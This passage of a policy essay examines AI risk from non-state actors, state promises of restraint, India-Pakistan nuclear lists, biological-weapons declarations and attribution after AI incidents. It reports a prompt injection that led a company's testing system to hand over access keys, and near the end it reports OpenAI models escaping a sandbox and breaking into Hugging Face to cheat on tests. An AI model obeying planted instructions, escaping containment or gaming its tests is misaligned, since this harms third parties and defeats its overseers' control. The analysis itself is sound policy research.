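Accidents are the least documented. Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control over an AI system the most speculative of the dangers they examine and decline to break it into numerical factors. Anthropic describes a case at an AI company that was close to an accident. The Russian-speaking extortionist planted malicious instructions in material that the company's automated testing system was processing. The system handed over its access keys, which the extortionist used to attack other targets. The company intended no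 harm, but the incident was partly an attack and partly a security failure, so it is weak evidence of how often a firm's AI might cause serious harm without an attacker.

Proxies are hard to classify as state or non-state actors. Anthropic investigated Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. The freelancers claimed funding from Russia's defense ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were not a state entity. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, apparently for paying clients. Few real readers responded. Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed the work, but could not identify the clients. Evidence of government payment could change either case's classification to state activity.

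### What the trials of biological misuse measured

Biological weapons are the main reason to fear that a small group could one day kill on the scale of a war. How much AI appears to help such a group depends heavily on whether researchers test knowledge or laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), but that does not mean an amateur with o3 could do a virologist's job.

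*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

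Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts had expected a much bigger difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

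So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against an enormous benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it is compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

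AI helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, multiplying their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Laboratory work additionally requires manual skill and the judgment to notice when something has gone wrong. Novices may also miss a model's mistakes. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

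The trial by Hong and colleagues also left out some of the hardest parts. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary supplies, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real group would have to acquire equipment and regulated materials without attracting attention, get the whole process to work, and then find a way to use the result. AI advice may help with some of this, but the trial did not measure it.

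The models in the trial are now well over a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Testing has not kept up with these advances. Before releasing its Beam model in November, the AI developer Reflection compared how well novices could plan a dangerous project with Beam and with the open-weight Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that this comparison was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. It also tested only what Beam would add to a model that people could already download. If every developer uses existing models as the baseline, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

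### Qi Haotian's argument about combinations

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan lists what AI might do for terrorists or criminals, including cyberattacks, deepfakes, biological weapons and autonomous drones. The essay is part of a collection by participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. Like most such lists, Chan's takes one danger at a time. In a reply, Qi Haotian broadly agrees with Chan but argues that the worst dangers come from several conditions occurring together.

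Qi names five:

- the capability AI adds to what an actor could already do;
- the speed and scale that automation allows;
- the difficulty of attribution, or establishing who was responsible;
- links between AI and other sensitive technologies, such as biology or weapons;
- gaps in law enforcement and regulation, especially across borders.

For example, an AI tool for biological design becomes most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. Qi calls this "contextual risk", as opposed to risk from capability alone.

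The ShinyHunters thefts fit four of the five conditions. AI agents added skill and speed, stolen keys disguised the users, and resellers of stolen access operated across borders. The link to a physical technology was weak, which may be one reason the harm was mostly stolen data and extortion. The laboratory trial tested only the first condition, so we can't infer from it how dangerous a well-supplied group in a poorly policed country would be.

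However, Qi doesn't weight the five conditions, so the argument gives no basis for ranking the dangers or estimating how much AI contributes to each. Qi does explain why state and non-state risks are hard to separate cleanly. Models, cloud services and skilled people move between companies, universities and governments, and a weakness in one place can give an attacker an opening in another.

Small conflicts can also lead to large ones. Kempkey and colleagues model the chance that a war outside the great powers grows into a war between them as

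rate of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers join opposing sides × chance of escalation × chance that de-escalation fails.

According to one account, the Cold War's proxy conflicts never caused a great-power war, partly because governments could communicate and had hours to decide. AI could shorten that time and expose governments to false information while they decide. Most of the harm from a militia's drone attack might therefore come from how two governments respond to it.

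The three researchers set out to challenge the assumption that smaller conflicts matter far less than great-power conflict as a source of catastrophe. They conclude that it is poorly supported, but they do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they have nothing to compare their findings with. Their probability ratings cover how likely a danger is to rise, but not by how much. All the ratings depend on smaller states and armed groups gaining access to sufficiently capable AI.

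### The case that the worst harms still need a state

Some catastrophes are probably beyond private groups. AI can't supply the material for a nuclear attack, for example, and Kempkey and colleagues cite the US National Academies' conclusion that terrorists could carry out such an attack only with a state's complicity or after a state or its controls had failed.

The researchers in the recorded biological cases also had institutional support. In four of Anthropic's five examples, they had state funding or worked with state-linked laboratories. One grant application proposed work at a military research institute to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can help with vaccines. But the scientists had the training, facilities and money that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked.

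This evidence is biased, though. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search among state institutions can't show how many private groups are trying something similar. Anthropic also wouldn't see a group that used only a downloaded model.

States also have more use for what they steal. Anthropic tracked a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, many connected with Ukraine's government and military, and copied a drone maker's development software. A criminal could have taken the same files but would have had no army to use them. A government can also pay staff to keep an operation running for years and buy computing power openly. The strongest counterargument is Anthropic's own view that state hackers and criminals now differ more in intent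 than in sophistication. Its cases support this for breaking into networks and stealing data, but not for building weapons, where most of the groups it found had links to Chinese or Russian defense work.

### How the risk divides

Private actors clearly account for a large share of the recorded cyber harm. In one ShinyHunters operation, an attacker took data from thousands of organizations, and Anthropic reported no government behind it. The available evidence doesn't support a percentage for private actors' share of catastrophic harm, because that depends on rare events that nobody can count.

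The share of harm that comes from private actors depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe caused by a state is. In an invented example, private actors cause 100 units of harm every year, and a state-caused catastrophe would cause 50,000. If the yearly chance of that catastrophe is one in a hundred, its expected harm is 500 units a year, and states account for five-sixths of the total. If the chance is one in a thousand, its expected harm is 50 units, and private actors account for two-thirds. No trial or threat report can establish which probability is right. Adding a small chance of a privately made biological weapon would change the result again.

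The premise that much of the risk lies outside declared programs is easier to defend, because those programs leave out secret state activity as well as private crime. Russia's theft of drone software, for example, is state conduct that Moscow would hardly describe to another government. The share of risk outside declared programs must therefore be larger than the share from non-state actors, whatever that turns out to be.

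## What a promise about a national program still tells a rival

When danger grows elsewhere, a promise about a declared program covers a smaller share of the total risk, but it can still prevent as much harm as before. It loses value only if it does less to reduce the dangers it covers.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose a government adds up the losses it could suffer from AI in a rival country over the next ten years, weighting each by its probability. Some would come from deliberate state attack, ordered by the rival's leaders. Others would come from conflict through misreading, in which neither government wants a fight but one mistakes an exercise, an accident or a third party's attack for a hostile act by the other. The rest would be private harm, caused by criminals, terrorists and careless firms acting on their own.

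Declarations and promises of restraint can make attack and misreading less likely, but they do nothing about private harm. The loss they prevent is therefore

cut × (deliberate attack + misreading),

where the cut is the fraction by which the measure lowers those two losses. The figures in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Situation | Deliberate attack | Misreading | Private harm | Total | Cut | Loss prevented |
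|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before diffusion | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 20% | 18 |
| After diffusion, promise equally informative | 60 | 45 | 95 | 200 | 20% | 21 |
| After diffusion, promise less informative | 60 | 45 | 95 | 200 | 8% | 8.4 |

Before the capability spreads, the measure covers 90 percent of the risk and prevents 18 units of expected loss. Afterwards it covers only 52.5 percent of the risk but prevents 21 units, because more attackers create more incidents for governments to misread. The government is still worse off overall, since its remaining expected loss rises from 82 units to 179. But the fact that most of the new danger comes from private actors is not a good reason to drop the measure.

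The real threat to reassurance is the case in the last row, where the cut falls to 8 percent and the measure loses more than half its original value. The break-even cut is 18 divided by 105, or about 17 percent, below which the promise is worth less than it was before diffusion.

This accounting is greatly simplified. It counts a proxy attack ordered by a government as a deliberate attack, although the victim may see only a criminal group. Few measures would reduce both losses equally. But the accounting separates three views that are easy to confuse. The first is that promises keep their value because state programs remain the most dangerous. The second is that promises lose their value because they miss the main risk. The third is that only certain promises keep their value, such as a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. These views differ mainly over how much promises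 reduce losses, which can't be determined from the amount of private harm.

### What makes the cut shrink

A promise lowers the danger of war only if the rival learns something from it. In the earlier example, a gesture that hostile states made with probability 0.3 was enough to win a wary rival's cooperation. With the same starting point, the gesture is no longer enough if hostile states make it with probability 0.45 or more. At 0.7, the rival's estimate that the other state is benign reaches only 0.39, below the 0.5 it needs to cooperate.

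Proxies make it easier for hostile states to give the same assurances as benign ones. A government that can pay a hacking group to attack a rival's power grid with a downloaded model gives up very little by promising that its own armed forces will never use AI to do so. The rival may not be able to tell hostile states from benign ones later, either. Even Anthropic, which could read the Russian drone freelancers' exchanges with its model, could not establish who was paying them.

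A government's promise not to use a model for attacks tells a rival more if the model can do things that no downloadable model can. If a downloadable model could do the same work, a hostile government could make the promise and lose nothing by keeping it. In July 2026, the leading American models could write exploits that the downloadable Kimi K3 could not, so the United States would have given up an advantage by promising not to use those models for attacks.

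A promise about one named model or skill quickly becomes outdated. Open models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so a promise about this spring's best model may cover little by winter. A promise about a government's most capable systems at any given time would last longer. Governments also have advantages that nobody can download, including trained staff, intelligence on their targets and armed forces that can exploit a successful intrusion. These keep a promise of restraint meaningful for longer than the lag between models would suggest.

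A very large lead causes the opposite problem. A state that far ahead would give up a great deal by keeping its promise, so the rival may not believe it.

### What a leading state could credibly show

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival even if it alone had AI that outperformed humans at most or all mental work. Some writers think such a lead would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not certain that this is possible, but they worry that a rival who believed it was might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

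The usual remedy for disbelief is a costly signal, but the most obvious kind, spending money that can't be recovered, fails here. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the United States, and V what an aggressive American government would gain by exploiting its advantage. If spending the money would avert the war, a restrained government would pay up to c. An aggressive one would pay up to c + V, because it would avoid the war and could exploit its advantage later. If c is 10 and V is 50, the restrained government would pay up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 60. The aggressive government would accept any price the restrained one would, so paying doesn't show a rival which kind of government it faces. The untrustworthy state has more to gain from being believed here, unlike in Kydd's model, where trustworthy states were more willing to pay for mutual cooperation.

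Penalizing a government only if it breaks its word works better in principle, because it changes what the government wants to do later. An aggressive government would hold back if the penalty were at least as large as V. But the usual penalty is a damaged reputation, and a state that dominated all others might not care much about its reputation. It is also not obvious that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

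Patell and Guest identify two reasons why today's evidence may not apply later. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a cost that looks large now could look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments and the people in them change, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence about whoever holds office when the advantage arrives.

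They propose combining several modest steps, none of which would be enough alone:

- regular diplomacy, which gives a rival repeated and recent evidence of American aims;
- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave;
- tighter oversight of secret weapons programs, including an end to the status that lets the defense secretary limit reports on some of them to a few members of Congress;
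- a larger role for Congress in any decision to strike first, so that a president who broke the promise would face opposition at home.

Their more speculative ideas include keeping many of the United States' AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would disable important American assets after an American first strike. They acknowledge that these ideas are far outside normal policy and that it is not obvious the United States should accept them.

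Any promise about the models themselves would be hard to verify. A rival would need to know that the American models it had heard of could not or would not help overpower it, and that no others existed. Ruling out a hidden model might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even after inspecting the known models, the rival would need to know that nobody had since undone their refusal training.

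More hopefully, a rival may not need much convincing. To fear for its survival, it must believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would use it to destroy or subjugate the rival. If it thinks each of these is 50 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, the combined probability is 12.5 percent. If diplomacy and new laws lower the third probability to 25 percent, the total falls to 6.25 percent. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show how weak evidence could keep a nervous government below the point at which it would choose war.

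Diffusion may help here. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who expects to catch up needs to trust the promise only until then. If open models stay a few months behind, no country's lead looks permanent, and the fear of a decisive advantage should ease. In the table above, the loss from deliberate attack stays at 60 after diffusion, but by this reasoning it could fall even as private harm rises. But the measured lags compare only models that testers can access, and a government that fears for its survival will worry most about the models it can't see.

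Patell and Guest argue that the American government's promises still matter even though private companies build the most capable American models. They note that the government buys from these companies, citing military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that had a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

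This supports the view that states remain the main source of fear, but it also shows that a narrow declaration would not be enough. If Beijing already counts a company's models as part of American power, a declaration that covers only the Pentagon's own projects leaves out what worries Beijing most. A useful promise would have to cover how the government will use any model, whoever built it.

The argument is largely theoretical, and no government has tried the full package. It addresses threats from states but not misuse by criminals and terrorists. Two older arrangements provide more useful evidence of what happens to promises between governments when other actors do serious harm.

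### India and Pakistan's lists of nuclear sites

Every January 1, India and Pakistan give each other the coordinates of their nuclear sites and promise not to attack them. The practice grew out of Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which made Pakistan fear that India would do the same to Pakistani facilities. According to Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear sites in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in 1985 not to attack each other's sites, and their governments signed a treaty in 1988.

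The treaty has three articles. Its text, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), commits each side to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly" any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The words "encouraging" and "indirectly" also rule out sending a militant group to do the damage. The treaty provides no inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help implement the treaty, but India feared this would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan gave way.

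India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations in 1992 and have done so every year since. *Exchange of lists of nuclear installations between Pakistan and India* (2009), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the exchange on January 1, 2009, a few weeks after militants attacked Mumbai. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, noted at the time that the attacks had derailed a peace process of about five years.

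India and Pakistan's exchange of nuclear installation lists survived a harder test in 2025. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organizing the attack, but Pakistan denied this and called the attack a false flag operation. India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on May 10. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, calls the conflict their most severe military confrontation since the 1971 war. India also announced that it would suspend the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 river-sharing agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. Yet the two governments exchanged their lists as usual the following January (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual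 exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, 2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

The fighting strained the promise. India hit an airbase at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where some reports place an underground nuclear store. "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there," an Indian air marshal said on May 12, as quoted in The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency said it had no information of any radiation leak. In August 2026, India's former defense chief, General Anil Chauhan, gave a different account of the smoke seen over the hills. He said India had sent loitering munitions, which circle while they search for a target, to find radars around Sargodha, and one might have run out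 of time and come down on a hill. Pakistan "categorically" rejected this and said that no strategic site had been damaged, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026).

If Chauhan is right, India probably complied with the treaty, which covers only actions "aimed at" causing damage. But a weapon that chose its own targets would still have landed beside a suspected nuclear store during a war. A promise about intentions can't prevent that kind of accident, though it might help a government believe the explanation.

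How much the lists contribute to this is uncertain. Mehmood credits them with calming fears of attack and letting both countries spend less on air defenses around their sites, but much of the evidence is inference. For example, Mehmood writes that both militaries "presumably" load the listed coordinates into their weapons as places not to hit. Critics reply that nuclear deterrence would protect the sites without any lists. Deterrence and the treaty have both been in place for most of the same period, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

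The lists reveal little about what either country has. The only published ones, from 1999, give coordinates in degrees and minutes without seconds. Mehmood calculates that this and other deliberate vagueness place a site somewhere within a circle of three to six kilometers' radius, an area of up to about 113 square kilometers. The lists may also omit sites. Mehmood argues that this would not break the treaty, because each government decides what to put under the treaty's protection. That is a generous reading of a text that requires each party to give the location of "its nuclear installations and facilities". In *Through the Sands of Time* (2024), Akhtar, from Pakistan, and Neog, from India, accept that nobody can check whether the lists are complete. They attribute the agreement's survival to its narrow scope and modest aims.

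The case shows that a limited promise about what two governments do to each other can outlast militant attacks, even when one government blames the other for them. It does not show that such a promise reduces those attacks or stops them from leading to war. The 2025 crisis began with militant violence, which the lists don't cover.

The India-Pakistan case may even show a drawback of reassurance. Drawing on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, McClafferty concludes that both sides felt nuclear escalation was under control and so took greater risks with conventional weapons. She attributes this to mutual nuclear deterrence, not the lists, but any promise that makes the worst outcome seem remote could have a similar effect. In the table's terms, a measure might lower the loss from nuclear attack while raising the loss from smaller clashes.

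Other agreements between the two countries have not held up as well. Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports that in September 2026 India said a Pakistani warship had collided with an Indian one, in breach of a 1991 agreement that also requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major exercises. The agreement with the best record is therefore a poor basis for judging confidence-building measures in general.

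### Declarations about biological weapons

Declarations have a much worse record in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send one another yearly declarations, at first mainly about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biological defense programs, past weapons programs, and factories making licensed human vaccines, including private ones. Chan's colleague Michael O'Hanlon, replying to the essay on non-state actors, notes that a system for verifying the convention has been hard to achieve, partly because laboratories are smaller and harder to recognize than missile bases or reactors.

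The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies, but it secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a state organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Soviet Union took part in the declarations from the beginning but left out the weapons work. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program only in 1992.

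Western governments learned far more from other sources. An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program.

The declarations failed for the reason the probability calculation suggests. A government with a secret program could fill in the forms as easily as an innocent one, at almost no risk, so a completed form was no evidence of innocence. For decades, fewer than half the members sent in a form in a typical year, so a missing one wasn't evidence of guilt either.

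The declarations did not cover Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried to make and spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. Japan belonged to the convention, but its officials could not have declared the sect's laboratories because they did not know what the sect was doing in them. The biological attacks failed. In one, in 1993, members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but they used a strain that veterinarians use as a vaccine. The sect's best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people and injured thousands with sarin, a chemical weapon that this convention doesn't cover.

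These two omissions support different conclusions, though they are often cited together as proof that declarations miss what matters. The Aum case shows that an honest government can't declare what it doesn't know, and this applies directly to a criminal group with a downloaded model. But the Soviet program was far more dangerous, and a government was hiding it. On this evidence, the worst failure of declarations involved a state they were meant to cover, and better information about private groups would not have fixed it.

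Aum's failure with biological weapons also doesn't show that private groups will keep failing. The sect had money and scientifically trained members but lacked skills that AI might one day supply.

The two arrangements differ mostly in what each government promised. India would know within minutes if Pakistan bombed one of its reactors, and a promise not to attack listed sites works for every site on the list, even if others are missing. A promise not to possess something that can be hidden is only as reliable as the search for it, and one omission can make the whole declaration false.

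By that standard, a declaration that a country has no dangerous AI model resembles the Soviet forms. A promise not to bomb a rival's large data centers would be closer to the Indian and Pakistani one, because the sites are hard to hide and the damage would be obvious. A promise not to launch cyberattacks falls in between, because the victim may discover the damage without knowing who caused it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

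The United States and China have already made one promise about military AI that the spread of AI barely affects. Meeting in Lima, Peru, in late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Downloading a model does not give criminals a nuclear arsenal, so only a government with nuclear weapons can keep or break this promise, however capable open models become.

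The case for it rests on moments when a person's judgment overrode a warning or a plan. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes three from the Cold War. In 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and private bargaining over the air strikes on Cuba that almost all his advisers recommended. In September 1983, Soviet sensors mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. That November, Soviet forces readied real nuclear weapons after watching NATO load dummy warheads in an exercise, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind.

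An AI system trained on the military doctrine of the time might have chosen differently in each case, according to Brookings. This is speculation, and Brookings concedes that a good system might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would. The three crises are also a biased sample of human judgment, because they all ended well and a nuclear war might have left nobody to write about it. They do show that warning systems produce convincing errors and that a person with time to doubt them can be valuable.

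The promise is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Zheng Lefeng, another participant in the dialogue that produced Chan's essay, calls it "largely symbolic". A government planning a nuclear attack would want to make the decision itself anyway, so it would give this promise as readily as a peaceful government would. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The promise also allows AI earlier in the process, so a leader might base the final decision on a threat assessment written by software. Brookings argues for extending the promise to conventional strikes on nuclear weapons, which the Cuban crisis suggests could start a nuclear war just as surely.

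The promise's main value is protection against misreading. A person who questions a false alarm is useful whether clouds, a software fault or a hacker caused it, and diffusion may make false alarms caused by hackers more common. If the promise cut the loss from misreading by a tenth but did nothing about deliberate attack, it would save 3 units before diffusion and 4.5 afterwards in the illustrative figures. That benefit depends on both governments keeping the promise, but not on either learning anything about the other's intentions.

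The evidence best supports the view that only some promises keep their value, though the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is not the only one that does. Promises keep the most value when they concern acts that only a government can carry out and that the other side would notice. The promise not to attack nuclear sites meets both conditions. Human control is also a matter only for governments, but a rival can't count on noticing a breach, so that promise can make accidents less likely without building much trust. General descriptions of a national AI program keep the least value, since the rival can't check them and much of what it fears may be in private hands.

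A broad promise not to use AI for attacks is still worth making while a government's systems are clearly ahead of anything on the internet, provided it covers proxies and privately built models. If the lead disappears or proxies go undetected, the last row of the table becomes the realistic case. Zheng argues that the United States and China have more to gain from keeping dangerous capabilities away from third parties than from restraining each other. In the illustrative figures, whether that is true seems to depend on whether rivals still believe the promise. After diffusion, a measure that cut private harm by only a tenth would save 9.5 units, more than the 8.4 that a weakened promise would save but less than half of the 21 from one that rivals still believed.

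## Attacks and accidents of unknown origin, and the incident channel

A promise not to attack works best when the other side would notice a breach and know who was responsible. After an AI incident, it is often unclear who was responsible. When a hospital network goes down or a power company finds an intruder in its systems, investigators may need days to tell whether a rival government, a criminal group or a malfunctioning AI agent did it. Until they know, the victim's government has to decide what to do about a suspect it can't rule out.

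### How a private attack becomes a crisis between states

Investigators have long treated the difficulty of an attack as a clue to who carried it out. If only a few governments can build a certain tool, finding that tool points to a government. Once anyone can download a model that builds something similar, the tool could have come from a criminal almost as easily as from a spy agency.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the clue loses. Suppose a country suffers 100 serious intrusions, 20 by a rival state and 80 by private groups. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds that the rival is behind a particular intrusion are 1 to 4. Investigators then find the sophisticated tool and update:

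new odds = old odds × (share of state attacks that use the tool ÷ share of private attacks that use it).

| | Before the tool spreads | Once anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| State attacks that use the tool | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Private attacks that use the tool | 1.6 of 80 (2%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Ratio of the two shares | 40 | 1.33 |
| Chance that the rival did it, if investigators find the tool | 91% | 25% |

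The number of intrusions that look as if a state might be behind them has risen from about 18 to 64. Private groups carried out 48 of the 64, so the chance that a state was behind any one of them is 25 percent. A careful government would not retaliate with force at those odds, but each intrusion still gives officials a reason to suspect the rival.

A one-in-four chance can also justify steps short of retaliation. Let L be the loss from failing to respond to a real state attack, M the loss from acting against an innocent state, and p the chance that the state is guilty. Acting makes sense if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × M. If L is four times M, acting makes sense whenever p exceeds 20 percent. A government could therefore reasonably put its forces on alert or disable suspicious servers in the rival's territory. If the rival is innocent, it sees an unprovoked hostile act, and a criminal's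 intrusion has become a dispute between two states. This is the reason for the earlier assumption that diffusion raises the expected loss from misreading.

The example exaggerates the problem in some ways. Governments have other evidence, such as intercepted messages and informants, which stays useful no matter how many people download a model. The initial odds would also shift towards private groups as their attacks multiplied. On the other hand, the example leaves out proxies, which can't be classed simply as state or private.

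### What a reply is worth

The victim's government can ask the rival directly. A bare denial, like a promise of peace, is easy to make whether or not it is true, so it leaves the chance that the rival is guilty at 25 percent.

A reply that the victim can check is more useful. The rival might hand over account records, preserve a copy of the AI system involved or invite the victim's experts to join the investigation. Suppose an innocent state gives such a reply 90 percent of the time and a guilty one, using forged or selected records, 15 percent of the time. Because an innocent state is six times as likely to give it, the reply lowers the chance of guilt from 25 percent to about 5. An innocent state would have found it harder to clear its name before the tool spread, when the evidence against it was stronger and the same reply would have lowered the chance of guilt only from 91 percent to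 about 63.

On the same assumptions, the estimated probability that a rival is guilty rises to 74 percent if it gives no checkable reply. That would be unfair to a government that didn't know what had happened on its territory. If an innocent government learned of only half of such incidents, and so gave a checkable reply 45 percent of the time, a reply would lower the probability of guilt to 10 percent and silence would raise it to 34 percent. The victim can infer nothing from the silence of a government that ignores calls whether or not it is guilty.

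An incident channel is a standing line through which one government can warn or question another about a serious AI incident. For it to work, the government that answers must be able to provide information the caller can check. The developer's records could supply that information for a hosted model, but both governments may lack records of a downloaded copy running on rented machines in a third country.

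### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Weak attribution also affects states' decisions. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky modeled a defender facing several possible attackers. Each attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the risk of retaliation. The defender sees an unreliable signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty.

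In this model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then run a smaller risk of punishment, so they attack more too. If downloadable AI models lead criminals to attack more often, states gain better cover for their own attacks, even if no government has become more hostile.

Better attribution doesn't always solve this problem. Baliga and colleagues found that deterrence improves if the defender reduces false alarms or detects more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify, but deterrence can get worse if the defender pursues too much certainty. For example, a defender might retaliate whenever it is at least 60 percent sure who attacked. If a new forensic method splits those cases into some where it is 95 percent sure and others where it is 30 percent sure, it no longer retaliates in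 the doubtful cases, and some guilty attackers escape punishment. A defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, though that policy need not be harsher.

The model concerns punishment, and the accused has no chance in it to explain itself. An incident channel would add that chance. The model also fits some private groups badly, since a government can't easily threaten a criminal whose location it doesn't know.

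A third party might even want the wrong state to take the blame. Cold War strategists used the term catalytic war for a war between two larger powers that a smaller power or group provokes. With nuclear weapons this was a remote possibility, because few third parties could stage a convincing nuclear attack, but a convincing cyberattack requires much less. In the example, if every private attacker deliberately used the sophisticated tool while the rival state used it in only 80 percent of its attacks, finding the tool should slightly lower the probability that the state was responsible, from 20 percent to 17. Investigators who didn't realize that private attackers were planting the clue would suspect the state more.

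### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face, the American model repository. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, OpenAI had been testing them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The models found a weakness in it, got out, and went to Hugging Face for information that would help them pass the tests.

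Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 21, the week after the break-in, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, and the two companies began investigating together. Sherman does not mention any government involvement.

The attacker and the victim were American companies under one legal system, and they could expect to deal with each other again. OpenAI also controlled the models, so it could connect them with the intrusion. A wait of some days did little harm between two companies, but in that time either of two governments could have put its forces on alert.

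Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards rejected the material because the providers could not distinguish a defender examining malicious commands from an attacker preparing them. Hugging Face noted that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". It then turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai.

Open weights therefore help with attribution as well as undermining it. A victim can examine an attack on its own machines, without asking a foreign or domestic company for permission. Sherman uses the case to argue against judging models by their country of origin, while accepting that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors. The possibility of a backdoor would have mattered more if the attack had come from China, because an American company would have been relying on a Chinese model to examine it. The US government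 might have wanted to repeat the analysis with another model before believing it.

If the models had belonged to a Chinese developer, American investigators would have found an unusually capable intruder, linked to a Chinese company, searching an American AI company's systems for valuable information. After the White House's accusations in April, espionage would have been the obvious explanation. The models were actually trying to cheat on a test, but that would have sounded like an excuse.

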